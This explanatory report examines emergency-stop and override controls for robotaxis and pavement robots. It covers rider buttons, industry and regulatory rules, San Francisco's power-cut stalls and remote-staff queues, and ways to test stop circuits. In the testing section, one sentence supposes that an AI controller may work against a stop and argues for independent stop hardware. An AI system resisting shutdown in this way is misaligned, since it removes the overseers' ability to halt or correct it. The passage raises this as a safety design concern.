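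Waymo's pull-over button may have become harder to find. On 2 May 2026, Waymo's help page listed the button on the passenger screen itself, but by the end of that month it listed the button under the cabin preferences, which also cover temperature and legroom. If the cars changed too, a frightened rider now has to open a settings menu to reach it.

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and its ceiling button is the only physical button in the table that requests a stop directly. The button is marked STOP but makes the car pull over, which could take a while on a motorway. Tesla's instructions for it conflict. On one page, Tesla reserves the button for emergencies, but on another it lists the button among the ways to end a ride when the situation is not immediately dangerous. Further down, it warns riders not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger. Read literally,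 this leaves a rider who merely feels sick with no approved way to get out early.

The German operator MOIA has a similar labelling problem. Its test vehicles, which still carry safety drivers, have a red SOS/Stop button above the seat, but the instructions describe it as a way to reach the control centre. A rider who presses it to stop the vehicle and hears a ringing tone may think it is broken.

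### Pulling over and stopping in the lane

A car that pulls over keeps driving until it finds a suitable place outside the traffic. Stopping in its lane from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres if the car brakes at a moderate 4 m/s².

Pulling over can take far longer. On rides in San Francisco in early 2025, Smith found that a Waymo could drive on for several minutes and several blocks after a request to end the trip. A car that averages 20 km/h covers a kilometre in three minutes, which is far too long to wait if a passenger is choking. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all describe the manoeuvre without giving a time limit.

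Tesla seems to have recognised that the two stops serve different needs, but at first it gave riders only one. When its robotaxi service began in June 2025, an employee rode along as a safety monitor. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* reports that the monitor had a "Stop in Lane" control, while riders had only a pull-over option.

Cybercab riders can now stop the car in its lane by pulling the door lever fully upwards, which also releases the door mechanically. A light pull does nothing during the ride. Using the door lever makes sense because a panicking person will probably try the door anyway, but it opens the door before the car has stopped, when the person most needs to stay inside. A separate button could stop the car in its lane with the doors still shut.

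Tesla tells riders to use the lever if they are in imminent danger or if the car does not stop after they ask it to pull over, but it doesn't say how long to wait. Riders in the back can't easily tell whether the car is looking for a parking space or has failed to register the request. A spoken message such as "Stopping in about 40 seconds, after the junction" would help them decide whether they need the lever.

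The difference between stopping and pulling over matters most after a collision. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, in a copy from 3 June 2026, states that a robotaxi should stop in its lane when it detects a crash, and that the rider should tap "Pull Over" if it is still moving. But the Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over after hitting her. A rider who has felt a bump and heard a scream needs the car to stop where it is, yet Tesla recommends the button for pulling over.

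### The industry's advice

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that every commercial driverless taxi have an emergency stop that passengers can reach and use at any time. Its examples of emergencies are a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence from another passenger, and an outside event such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge. The car should respond in this order:

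1. It looks for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic lanes.
2. If there is none, it makes a controlled stop in its current path.
3. It may switch on its hazard lights and stay put until someone such as the fleet operator allows it to continue.

The word "immediately" separates this from an ordinary request to pull over. If a car at 50 km/h has a parking bay 60 metres ahead, it can drive on for about 2.6 seconds and then brake into the bay. If the next bay is 600 metres away, the car needs more than 40 seconds to reach it and should stop in its lane instead. The consortium gives no figure for the cut-off. A designer might choose five seconds for a fire, which gives the car time to clear a junction but not to drive to a distant bay.

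The consortium also wants riders to get immediate feedback, either from the car slowing down or from a voice announcing the stop. Slowing down is the better signal, since a deaf rider can feel it and it also begins the stop. If the car may stay stopped for a long time, a mechanism that works without the car's power must hold it in place. The car could also warn riders about passing traffic, because people who have just demanded an emergency stop are likely to jump out.

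A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), another industry group, published a best practice on the same subject. The group's director describes two features in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). An emergency stop brings the car to a controlled halt, and the fleet's staff may then restart it. An emergency call connects the rider to staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over.

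The AVSC asks for one or both of these, so a car with only a call button would comply. The 2019 paper recommended the stop itself. The AVSC's recommendation is weaker, because a call works only if the connection works and somebody answers. Smith waited several seconds for an agent at both Waymo and Apollo Go, on calls made when nothing was wrong. Zoox also warns of a possible brief delay before a call connects.

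According to the AVSC, the best practice also covers communicating with passengers, finding out what has happened, warning other road users and what to do after the stop. ANSI (2020), the US standards institute, reports that emergency features should differ noticeably from ordinary changes to the trip. This is sound advice, because riders should not have to tap the same icon in different ways to ask to get out and to report smoke.

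The AVSC compares its two features with the stop and call buttons in a lift. The comparison supports a call button better than a stop button, because a stopped taxi may be hit from behind, while a lift stopped between floors is in a shaft where nothing is about to run into it. In modern North American lifts for the public, passengers also usually can't use the stop switch without a key.

### Preventing misuse without shutting riders out

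An emergency stop may halt the car in live traffic, so both groups want safeguards against people pressing it by mistake or for fun. The 2019 paper mentions warning labels, control placement and two-motion activation, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. It leaves the choice among them to further research and notes that governments may have to intervene, as they have for emergency stops on trains.

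Two-motion activation would break ISO's single-action rule for machinery. A cover also prevents some of the people who most need the button from using it. Someone with one usable hand may be able to press the button but not open the cover, and a child who is taught the procedure may remember only half of it. The consortium itself tells developers to consider passengers with disabilities but doesn't explain how to reconcile that with the extra motion.

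Operators also use penalties and prohibitions. MOIA may exclude riders from its test if they misuse the emergency button. This doesn't slow down a real emergency stop, and it should discourage repeated misuse. But it may also discourage someone who is unsure whether a strange smell counts as an emergency. The operators in the dance workshops hesitated over similar doubts, even though they faced no threat of a ban. MOIA could easily promise riders that honest mistakes will have no consequences.

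Zoox understandably forbids riders to test the vehicle during a ride, so they may never have used the pull-over control before they need it. An operator could let riders practise while the car is parked, before they tap the button to start the trip.

Accidental presses are a particular problem for blind riders, who have to explore the cabin by touch. Evinced, an accessibility company, reports that when Lucy Greco, who is blind, rode in a Zoox, the only Braille label was on the overhead emergency call button, and her light touch as she read it started a call to emergency support. Evinced says staff asked her party not to press the button again unless there was an emergency. Moving the Braille to a plate beside the button would solve this without making the button harder to press.

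Blind riders can't find controls on a touchscreen by feel. On AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, a blind user asked Zoox to put everything on the car's touchscreen into its phone app too, where a screen reader can speak it. The comments refer to a 2026 version of the app. Riders can already call Zoox's staff from the app, and they can reach Waymo's staff by phone call or text, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. Both methods require a working phone.

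A rider may have no phone to use, because the battery has died or a friend ordered the car, so the in-car controls have to be enough on their own. The car may also be out of network range, where the rider can't call staff from either a phone or the car. The car's own computer should therefore be able to handle a stop request without a connection. According to Zoox's manual, staff confirm a pull-over request by voice before the car acts on it. If the car does wait for that confirmation, a lost connection could delay the stop. It would be safer for the car to start pulling over at once and let staff cancel the request.

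The 2019 paper leaves open whether riders should be able to cancel an emergency stop. Waymo lets them cancel a pull-over, which makes sense for an ordinary trip. But if a passenger stops the car because another passenger is attacking them, the attacker could also reach the screen and cancel the stop. Cancelling should therefore require a conversation with staff who can see the cabin, at least once the car has begun an emergency stop.

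Researchers at Loughborough University staged robotaxi emergencies in virtual reality and found that passengers typically recognise the danger, judge the risk, communicate with the car and then recover, according to the university's *Expert Comment*. If each of the first three steps takes a few seconds, ten seconds may pass before the car receives a request. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres, so a rider's button can rarely prevent a collision. It is more useful for emergencies that develop over a minute or so, such as illness, a small fire or a car that keeps driving in circles.

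### When riders needed control

In December 2024, a Waymo taking Mike Johns to an airport in Arizona repeatedly circled a car park. He filmed the incident, told a support agent that he had a flight to catch, and asked whether someone had hacked the car. The agent needed several minutes to get it back on course. Waymo later said the delay was just over five minutes and fixed the fault with a software update.

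Waymo's riders could already end a trip early, as Smith did a few weeks later, but news accounts of the incident describe only the call, so it is unclear whether the pull-over control would have worked. A car needs route planning to find a place to pull over, and the route planning may have been what failed. A command to brake in the car's current path would not have needed route planning, and would have carried almost no risk in a car park at walking pace.

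A stop button doesn't help passengers when people outside the car harass them. In San Francisco in autumn 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed stopped to avoid hitting them. Its pull-over control would not have helped her, because she needed the car to leave.

After several such incidents, Waymo listed riders' options in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Riders can call 911 through the app, which also alerts support staff, or ask the staff to call. They can also change the destination or have the car pull over. A May 2024 copy of an older Waymo safety page warns that the car may stay put until the police arrive and may speak to bystanders through an outside speaker.

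When people block the car, choosing a new destination, such as a police station, helps only once the road is clear. Until then, riders mainly need to know that the doors are locked and that someone is watching. They also need closed windows, which the Waymo agent who spoke to Smith could not operate remotely. Letting riders order the car to push forward would be reckless, because a frightened person can mistake an ordinary pedestrian for an attacker. If there is room, the car could still reverse or steer around the people by itself, and staff could suggest either maneuver.

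During a police operation, stopping immediately can be worse than stopping later. In December 2025, a Waymo with passengers aboard drove through a police standoff in downtown Los Angeles, past a suspect lying on the ground. Waymo said the car was there for no more than about 15 seconds. If a rider had asked it to pull over, it would probably have gone several streets before stopping. The delay would have helped, because an immediate stop would have left the car between the officers and the suspect.

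In floodwater, stopping in the lane is better than pulling over, because most roads slope down towards the edges and the water is usually deepest at the kerb. A rider who sees a flooded underpass ahead needs the car to stop in its lane and then turn round. Of the controls in the table, only the Cybercab's door lever offers this, and it would let water in if the rider pulled it too late.

Some riders can't operate the controls. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport agencies complained to the state regulator that Cruise's staff had called 911 three times in a few weeks about passengers who did not respond. All three were asleep. The cars had contacted staff without the riders' help, so the system worked as a safeguard against a medical emergency, but it also sent fire crews to wake people up. Staff could reduce such calls by first sounding a loud alarm and turning on the lights in the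 cabin, as long as this takes only seconds.

### What the rules require

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Section 6 of its Annex II gives riders these protections:

- Riders must have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle.
- In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe.
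- Riders must have a way out of a vehicle that is standing still, either through the doors or through an emergency exit.
- If the vehicle's safety concept relies on remote staff, riders must be able to call them by audio and video, using a clearly marked control. The staff must be able to see the cabin and the surroundings, and to open powered doors.

The European Commission requires that passengers be able to request a stop, so a car with only a call button would not comply. The resulting manoeuvre is closer to pulling over than to an emergency stop. The vehicle must stop "in the safest possible place" and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. The Commission sets no time limit, so a car that took four minutes to find a lay-by might well comply. It also doesn't specify a physical button, a position in the cabin or any protection against misuse.

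Unless traffic law sets a different rule, shuttles with standing passengers may not exceed an acceleration of 2.4 m/s² in any horizontal direction, including when braking, although emergencies can justify more. At that rate, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 14.5 metres to stop. Braking harder might protect the person who pressed the button but cause other passengers to fall.

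The clause on moving off again allows the vehicle to leave its safe state once self-checks or staff confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. This suits rider requests badly, because self-checks that can detect a recovered sensor can't tell whether a passenger still has chest pains. After a rider asks to stop, only a person should be able to let the vehicle move again.

The EU rules require the vehicle to log each minimal risk manoeuvre and, "as appropriate", the reason for it, but they do not list a rider's request among the events to record. If a rider presses the button repeatedly and the vehicle does not respond, there may be no record of the requests.

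The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March, leaves these provisions unchanged and mainly adds rules for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. In one of its tests, a person inside the car intervenes through the controls. The car passes if it then follows the strategy the manufacturer has declared, but the test doesn't specify what that strategy should do for the person. The amendment also lifts the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type, but only for self-parking cars, so driverless taxis approved under the small-series scheme remain few.

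UN Regulation No. 185 will have a wider reach once it is in force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicles, which would include small driverless pods. The October proposal would let riders take over only if they are available to drive. That condition makes sense for driving, but it would be wrong for stopping, because a drunk passenger or a ten-year-old who should not steer a taxi may still be the first to notice a fire.

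US federal safety standards are written for cars with drivers. The brake standard for passenger cars, for example, requires a foot control, so a manufacturer that leaves out the pedal needs an exemption unless the rule changes. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer if they are as safe as the standard requires. It can also exempt demonstration vehicles through a separate process, which it used for Zoox in August 2025. Zoox tells riders in its manual that they are in an exempted vehicle.

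An exemption can allow a car to have no brake pedal without necessarily requiring another control for riders. The federal standards do not require a passenger stop button, but NHTSA can attach conditions when it grants an exemption, which would be the natural time to require one. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars require a communication link between passengers and remote staff, but this does not let passengers stop the car themselves.

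Giving passengers a steering wheel would not help them much. Many have no licence, and one who grabs the wheel while the car is avoiding a cyclist could cause the crash they are trying to prevent. Waymo's cars still have a wheel, but the company forbids passengers to use it. Passengers also can't use the Cybercab's on-screen joystick, which emergency workers can unlock by calling Tesla and showing a badge, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*.

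### Whether riders should have an immediate stop

The best reason to give riders an immediate stop is that they can notice problems the car cannot detect. A car's sensors mostly face outwards and can't smell burning plastic, and a cabin camera may not distinguish a seizure from dancing. Riders can also notice when the driving has gone wrong, as Johns did, in which case it makes little sense to rely on the same software to find a parking space.

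However, a stop in traffic endangers people who had no part in the decision. A motorcyclist behind the taxi bears much of the risk, as does a passenger who then steps out into traffic. An attacker in the cabin could also use the control to stop the car immediately in a deserted street. Pranks and mistakes may far outnumber emergencies.

How wide the margin can be depends mostly on the road. Suppose a stop in a city lane leads to a serious injury once in 10,000 times, and a two-minute search for a parking place raises the chance of serious injury in a genuine emergency by five percentage points. Stopping immediately is then better if at least one press in 500 is genuine. On a fast motorway at night, where stopping in the lane might injure someone once in 100 times, at least one press in five would have to be genuine to justify an immediate stop. These rates are invented, but real estimates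 could be wrong by a factor of ten and the thresholds for the city and the motorway would still be very different.

The same figures can be used to assess a protective cover. Suppose the cover prevents 90% of needless presses but also keeps one in ten riders with a real emergency from using the button, so they have to wait for the car to pull over. In the city, the cover does more good than harm only if fewer than about 2% of presses are genuine. Operators know how often riders press the button and what staff find when they answer, so they could replace these guesses with counts. Until operators publish those counts, a plain button with a low collar is a better choice for city taxis than a covered one.

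The case for an immediate stop is strong at city speeds and weak on motorways. A taxi could have two controls, a pull-over option on the screen and a physical button, within reach of every seat, that makes the car start slowing at once. At up to about 50 km/h, the car would stop in its lane unless it could leave the traffic within about five seconds. On a motorway, it would slow, switch on its hazard lights, head for the hard shoulder and tell the riders by voice how long this would take. Tesla's door lever already varies its response with speed in roughly this way.

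A few places need an exception at any speed. The car should clear a railway crossing before it stops, and it should leave a short tunnel if there is smoke in the cabin. Train drivers can similarly delay a passenger's emergency brake. The exceptions should be few and short, and the car should announce them as it applies them. After a collision, no exception should let the car keep moving on its own, because a rider who presses the button may know that someone is underneath.

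## Controls for bystanders, emergency workers and remote staff

Passengers in a driverless taxi can request a stop. A pedestrian whose foot is under a delivery robot may have no such control, and a fire crew stuck behind an empty taxi may have to phone the company that runs it.

### A stop that anyone can press

Whoever is standing next to a pavement robot is usually best placed to free someone from it. ISO's rule on access to emergency stops would therefore cover the public on a pavement. Europe's new machinery law will probably require delivery robots to have an emergency stop.

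In the United States, states and cities write most of the rules for pavement robots. Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots requires brakes and a plate with the owner's contact details. A bystander can phone the owner to complain about a robot blocking a doorway, but calling takes too long when a robot has trapped someone's foot. Makers of indoor robots such as Pepper and Tiago already fit stop buttons that visitors could press.

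A public stop button on a delivery robot gives a thief little advantage, because the robot already stops when someone stands in its way. The main objection to the button is still that thieves and vandals will use it, so it should halt the wheels but leave the lid locked and the cameras, alarm and location tracker running.

Vandalism is a bigger problem because someone has to restart the robot. Suppose people needlessly press the stop button on each of 200 robots twice a month, or 4,800 times a year. If an employee has to visit the robot each time, at $30 a visit, the presses cost $144,000 a year. If the buttons prevent one serious injury every five years, valued at $500,000, they save only $100,000 a year.

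The annual cost would be lower if a passer-by could twist the button to release it and remote staff could then restart the robot after checking its cameras for two minutes. If only one press in ten still needed a visit and staff time cost $30 an hour, the annual cost would fall to about $19,000. On these invented figures, an easier restart could make a public button affordable. The cameras would have to show the ground around the wheels, because otherwise staff could restart the robot with someone still caught.

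A security robot also needs a public stop button, even though an intruder could press it. If the button cuts power only to the wheels, the robot can still film the intruder and call a guard. In 2016, the parents of a 16-month-old boy said that a security robot at a shopping centre in California had knocked him down and kept going. Knightscope, the robot's maker, said that the boy had run into it. A bystander could not have pressed a button in time to prevent the first contact, but could have stopped the robot from rolling on.

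Humanoid robots are harder for bystanders to stop safely, because anyone close enough to press a button on the robot is also close enough for it to fall on them. At public events, an attendant with a wireless stop could halt the robot from a distance. The robot would still need its own button in case the attendant is looking elsewhere when the robot grips someone's arm.

A button on the outside of a driverless car could keep a stopped car from setting off again, though it would be useless while the car is moving. After the Cruise collision, a bystander could have pressed a marked "hold" button to keep the car still until emergency workers arrived. People harassing passengers might also press it to stop the car from leaving, so remote staff should be able to release the car after checking around and underneath it.

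### The EU's test of an override from outside

The European Commission's current rules, from March 2026, cover automated valet parking, in which a driver gets out at a drop-off point and the car parks itself. They include a test in which someone performs the override action from outside while the car is driving. The car then has to leave its safe state. One permitted way is for a driver to switch to manual mode and drive.

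The test doesn't specify where the outside control should be, who may use it or how quickly the car must respond. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing. A manufacturer might therefore offer only a phone app for the owner or a switch in the car park's office, neither of which would help a pedestrian pinned against a pillar.

Red buttons on the pillars would be better, provided each one stopped every self-parking car on that floor. At the 30 km/h limit, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. The operating manual must already assign responsibility for each safety role and set out how to handle unexpected incidents, so it could also specify who may use these buttons and who may restart the cars.

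The companion test covers a person who intervenes from inside the car. If a manufacturer does not allow anyone aboard during parking, the system may operate only when no person or animal is in the car. The inside controls still matter if the car fails to detect a sleeping child.

### How emergency workers stop or move a driverless car

San Francisco's firefighters try several methods when a driverless car is in their way. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of several city departments, gives the order:

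1. A firefighter approaches the car and directs it with hand signals.
2. If the car doesn't respond, the crew speaks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone.
3. The company's staff try to move the car remotely.
4. If they can't, they may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

Every step after the first depends on someone at the company answering. The Cybercab's joystick, which Tesla has to unlock, has the same weakness.

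If cars recognised instructions better, more of them would move at the first step. The UK has proposed wording on this for the UN's guidance on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under this wording, the car would need a strategy for handling instructions to pull over, give way, stay put after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a road or refrain from overtaking. Police and other road-safety agents might give these instructions through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs.

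The summary of UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) doesn't mention the hand signals police officers use to direct traffic when traffic lights fail. This is a serious omission if the full guidance also leaves them out. Under the proposal, manufacturers could rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car, instead of making the car respond to hand signals. The draft was due for further work before a September session, and the guidance creates no new obligations.

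California goes further by setting time limits. The requirements in the table come from *California § 38751* (2024), which took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to vehicles with no human operator aboard.

| Means of control | Who may use it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | Answer within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads |
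| Two-way voice link on the car | The same officials, when near the car | Connect them to remote staff within 30 seconds |
| Manual override inside the car, if it has one | Police and firefighters | Give them access and training |
| Emergency geofencing order | The same officials as for the phone line | Tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |

The staff who answer must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This ability matters as much as answering within 30 seconds, because an agent who can only take a message can't get the car out of the way. Private ambulance crews may have to rely on the phone or voice link, since the clause on manual overrides lists only law enforcement and firefighters.

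The two-minute limit for a geofencing order applies to sending the instruction. A car at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so it could reach a fire before the company tells it to stay away. A direct link between the city's dispatch system and the company's software could cut the delay to seconds. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo for such a link at a city hearing in March, but Waymo's representative would not commit to one, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

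The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted matching regulations in April. The department may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a geofencing order, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each year, companies must also update their plans for working with first responders. Officials at the scene decide how long an order lasts. The department amended its draft on this point to match the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

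Driverless lorries of about 4.5 tonnes or more are exempt from the statute's clauses on voice links and manual overrides, though the department may write its own rules for them. The phone line and geofencing orders still apply. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, when a driverless lorry needs a detour, remote staff must follow first responders' directions and confirm that the lorry can legally and physically use the new route. Confirming this could take longer than a fire crew wants to wait.

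The voice-link rule may face a legal challenge. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that federal law may override the rule because NHTSA regulates vehicle equipment. The phone line looks less vulnerable to this challenge because it is a service rather than vehicle equipment.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies answer calls within 30 seconds. While the department was drafting its rules, SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The department's summary of the adopted rules includes reports on immobilised cars and hard braking, but not on response times. Without those figures, the public may learn of long waits only after an emergency.

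### Cars that have blocked emergency crews

By 7 August 2023, driverless cars had impeded San Francisco's first responders more than 50 times, according to the city's transportation agency, SFMTA. The cars had driven over fire hoses and entered active emergency scenes.

The most detailed records come from 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Between 2 pm and midnight, the city recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the 42 reports mentioned emergency services. Fire department records identify three cases in which Waymo's cars affected its work:

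- At the substation fire, a Waymo was blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews.
- A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5.14 pm. Staff called Waymo at 5.28 and again at 5.55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire engine or other unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown. The city had sent messages to avoid the area at 5.32 and 5.37, but a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5.53.

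The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line that afternoon and evening, which together lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA says the true number of incidents was probably higher, because crews put emergency work ahead of paperwork. SFMTA also says first responders moved at least four cars, while Waymo says they moved two.

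These records show that the emergency line failed during the power cut, when the city most needed it. They can't show whether the delays harmed anyone, and they don't cleanly separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut, which also caused traffic jams. The line had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

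The problem has also occurred outside San Francisco. KQED reports that on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

### Advising a car and driving it

Remote staff can intervene in two ways. In remote assistance, they answer a question or suggest a route, and the car's software still steers, brakes and watches for obstacles. In remote driving, they steer and brake the car over a network connection. California's new rules allow both and set licensing and training requirements for the staff.

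Waymo's remote staff advise its cars. If a car cannot determine whether a junction with dead traffic lights is clear, it may send them a request to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer.

Delay matters much more for remote driving. Suppose the camera picture and the return command together take 0.4 seconds, and the remote driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 50 km/h, the car travels 26 metres before it starts to brake, while at 10 km/h it travels only about 5. Remote driving is therefore better for moving a stranded car slowly out of a junction than for taking over a car at full speed.

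A stationary car can wait a few seconds for advice from remote staff, but that advice can go out of date. A pedestrian may step off the kerb just after a staff member confirms that the road is clear, so the car has to keep checking with its own sensors. Remote staff also see only what the cameras capture. They can't crouch to look under the car, as the Cruise collision showed, and may not notice a signal from an officer who is out of view.

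The connection can fail, especially when a disaster brings down mobile networks. The California DMV requires a redundant communications network and continuous monitoring of the link to the car. Companies must also describe what the car does if the link weakens or fails, and that behavior becomes a separate test case.

The first versions of the UN working group's regulations don't address remote assistance, so the group has put it on a list of topics for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But the proposed guidance would let manufacturers rely on remote intervention to deal with police instructions.

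The number of cars each remote operator covers is unclear. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each if all 70 work at once. If 70 is the whole workforce and each works 40 hours a week, an average of about 17 are on duty at any time, each covering about 180 cars. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, says that at the same hearing Waymo declined to give the ratio.

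Some of the operators work in the Philippines, and one of the city's supervisors found this hard to justify in an emergency. Waymo said that their location had no effect on the events of 20 December. In its account, cars waited because too many had requested help at once, which supports this claim.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that some lights were out by noon on 20 December but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours.

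At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. Suspending a service doesn't immediately remove its cars from the road, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

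At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the state's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. One car could stop several times, so the "more than 1,500 stalled taxis" reported by both KQED and SFCTA is the number of stops.

Waymo says some of these stops came from congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dead traffic lights. It also says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But even a small share of failures can block a city if they happen at junctions. The total doesn't show how long the stops lasted, and Waymo has kept its detailed reports to the state confidential.

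Some stalled taxis blocked other taxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately. A map of all the stalled cars would help staff start with the one at the front of the jam.

Koopman, who studied the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, but the cars' design contributed. Each car's cautious behavior was reasonable for a single broken light, but Waymo had kept the confirmation rule from its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars to support.

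Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that are out. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks at junctions where other drivers are confused. Waymo should compare collisions and near misses with and without the checks before treating fewer requests as an improvement.

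### When every car asks at once

A calculation with invented inputs shows why the queue can grow so quickly. The inputs are invented because Waymo's answers to the state give neither the number of requests per car nor the time each one takes. In this example, a company has 800 cars on the road. Each car sends one help request every two hours of driving, and each request takes 1.5 minutes of staff time.

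Remote staff receive 400 requests an hour, which take 600 minutes to handle, enough to keep ten people constantly busy. The company puts 13 on duty because requests sometimes arrive in random clusters. In a power outage, each car sends requests ten times as often.

| | Normal evening | Requests rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour of driving | 0.5 | 5 |
| Requests per hour with every car driving | 400 | 4,000 |
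| Staff needed just to keep pace | 10 | 100 |
| Requests that 13 staff can answer per hour | 520 | 520 |
| Average time a car waits, including the answer | About 1.7 minutes | About 80 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | About 11 | About 700 |

The queue levels off at about 700 because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. About half the fleet would be stopped within ten minutes. If a manager suspended the service 55 minutes after requests surged, as Waymo did, the jam would already be almost as bad as it could get.

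If better information about the power cut removed 80% of requests during the extra-busy period, each car would still send one request an hour. The 13 staff would still be unable to keep up, and about 280 cars would be standing still at any moment. The staff could keep up only if the company removed about 87% of requests.

Calling in more staff takes time, and keeping 100 people ready for a rare power cut is expensive. Taking cars off the road is cheaper. In this example, 13 people can support only about 100 moving cars during the surge, so the company should stop accepting new trips as soon as requests start to climb and park empty cars while they can still move.

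The car also needs a fallback so that it doesn't wait indefinitely. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, it could leave the junction by the simplest safe turn and park. It should stay put if people are too close or it can't see well enough, but staff would get to those cases sooner because fewer cars would be in the queue.

Calls from emergency crews should never join that queue. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its emergency line, according to SFCTA. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours. If the calls had come at random and each had taken five minutes, two people with no other duties could have answered about nine in ten of them immediately. They would also need field crews nearby, because some cars would still be unable to move after they answered the call.

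## Testing the override before release and in service

San Francisco's dispatchers did not learn how long Waymo's emergency line could keep them on hold until they needed it during a power cut. A manufacturer can find many such failures earlier by testing the equipment, then the people who will use it, and then both again once the machines are in service.

### The path from the control to the motor

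A stop control should work even when the machine's main software has failed, because that failure may be the reason someone is pressing it. On a delivery robot, the button can act directly on the circuit that powers the motors, so it still works if the navigation program has frozen. An AI controller may also work against a stop, and Perez argues that the means of stopping should be independent of the controller.

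The simplest test is to crash the main software, press the button and see whether the machine stops. Testers should also overload the processor, which can delay a stop without preventing it.

The Siemens humanoid might fail this test. Its balancing software, the program that receives the stop command, and the timer that should halt the robot when messages stop all run on the same computer, so a crash could disable all three at once. Ding and colleagues never crashed the robot's own computer in their connection-failure trials. A separate, safety-rated computer would protect the stop command, but the robot would still need its balancing software to stay upright.

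A touchscreen can't serve as a machine's emergency stop, according to engineers from the sensor maker Sick in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024). Pressing an emergency stop has to force an electrical contact open, which an on-screen button can't do. The screen may also lose power, or someone may reprogram it. Machinery rules don't cover taxis, but a rider facing a frozen screen has the same problem.

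### How two channels expose a single fault

A typical emergency stop button opens two contacts, each with its own wires to the safety controller. If one contact welds shut, pressing the button still opens the other and the machine stops. The controller then detects that only one line opened and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. With a single contact, nobody would discover the weld until they pressed the button and the machine failed to stop.

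The controller can detect some faults before anyone presses the button by sending short test pulses down each line. A pulse that appears on the wrong line reveals a short circuit. After each stop, the controller can also check that both contactors that cut the power have opened.

Two channels help much less if one cause, such as water in the button housing, disables both. Ding and colleagues cite a calculation based on the assumption that 10% of failures disable both channels. On that assumption, and without self-tests, a second channel cuts the failure rate by at most a factor of ten.

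Testers can create faults in the stop circuit one at a time, for example by bridging a contact with a wire, shorting the circuit's two lines together or jamming a contactor closed. With each fault in place, pressing the stop button should still stop the machine, and the machine should then not restart. Cutting a cable should stop the machine without anyone pressing the button. A pull-rope switch has to detect a slack or broken rope, so testers should loosen the rope and then cut it.

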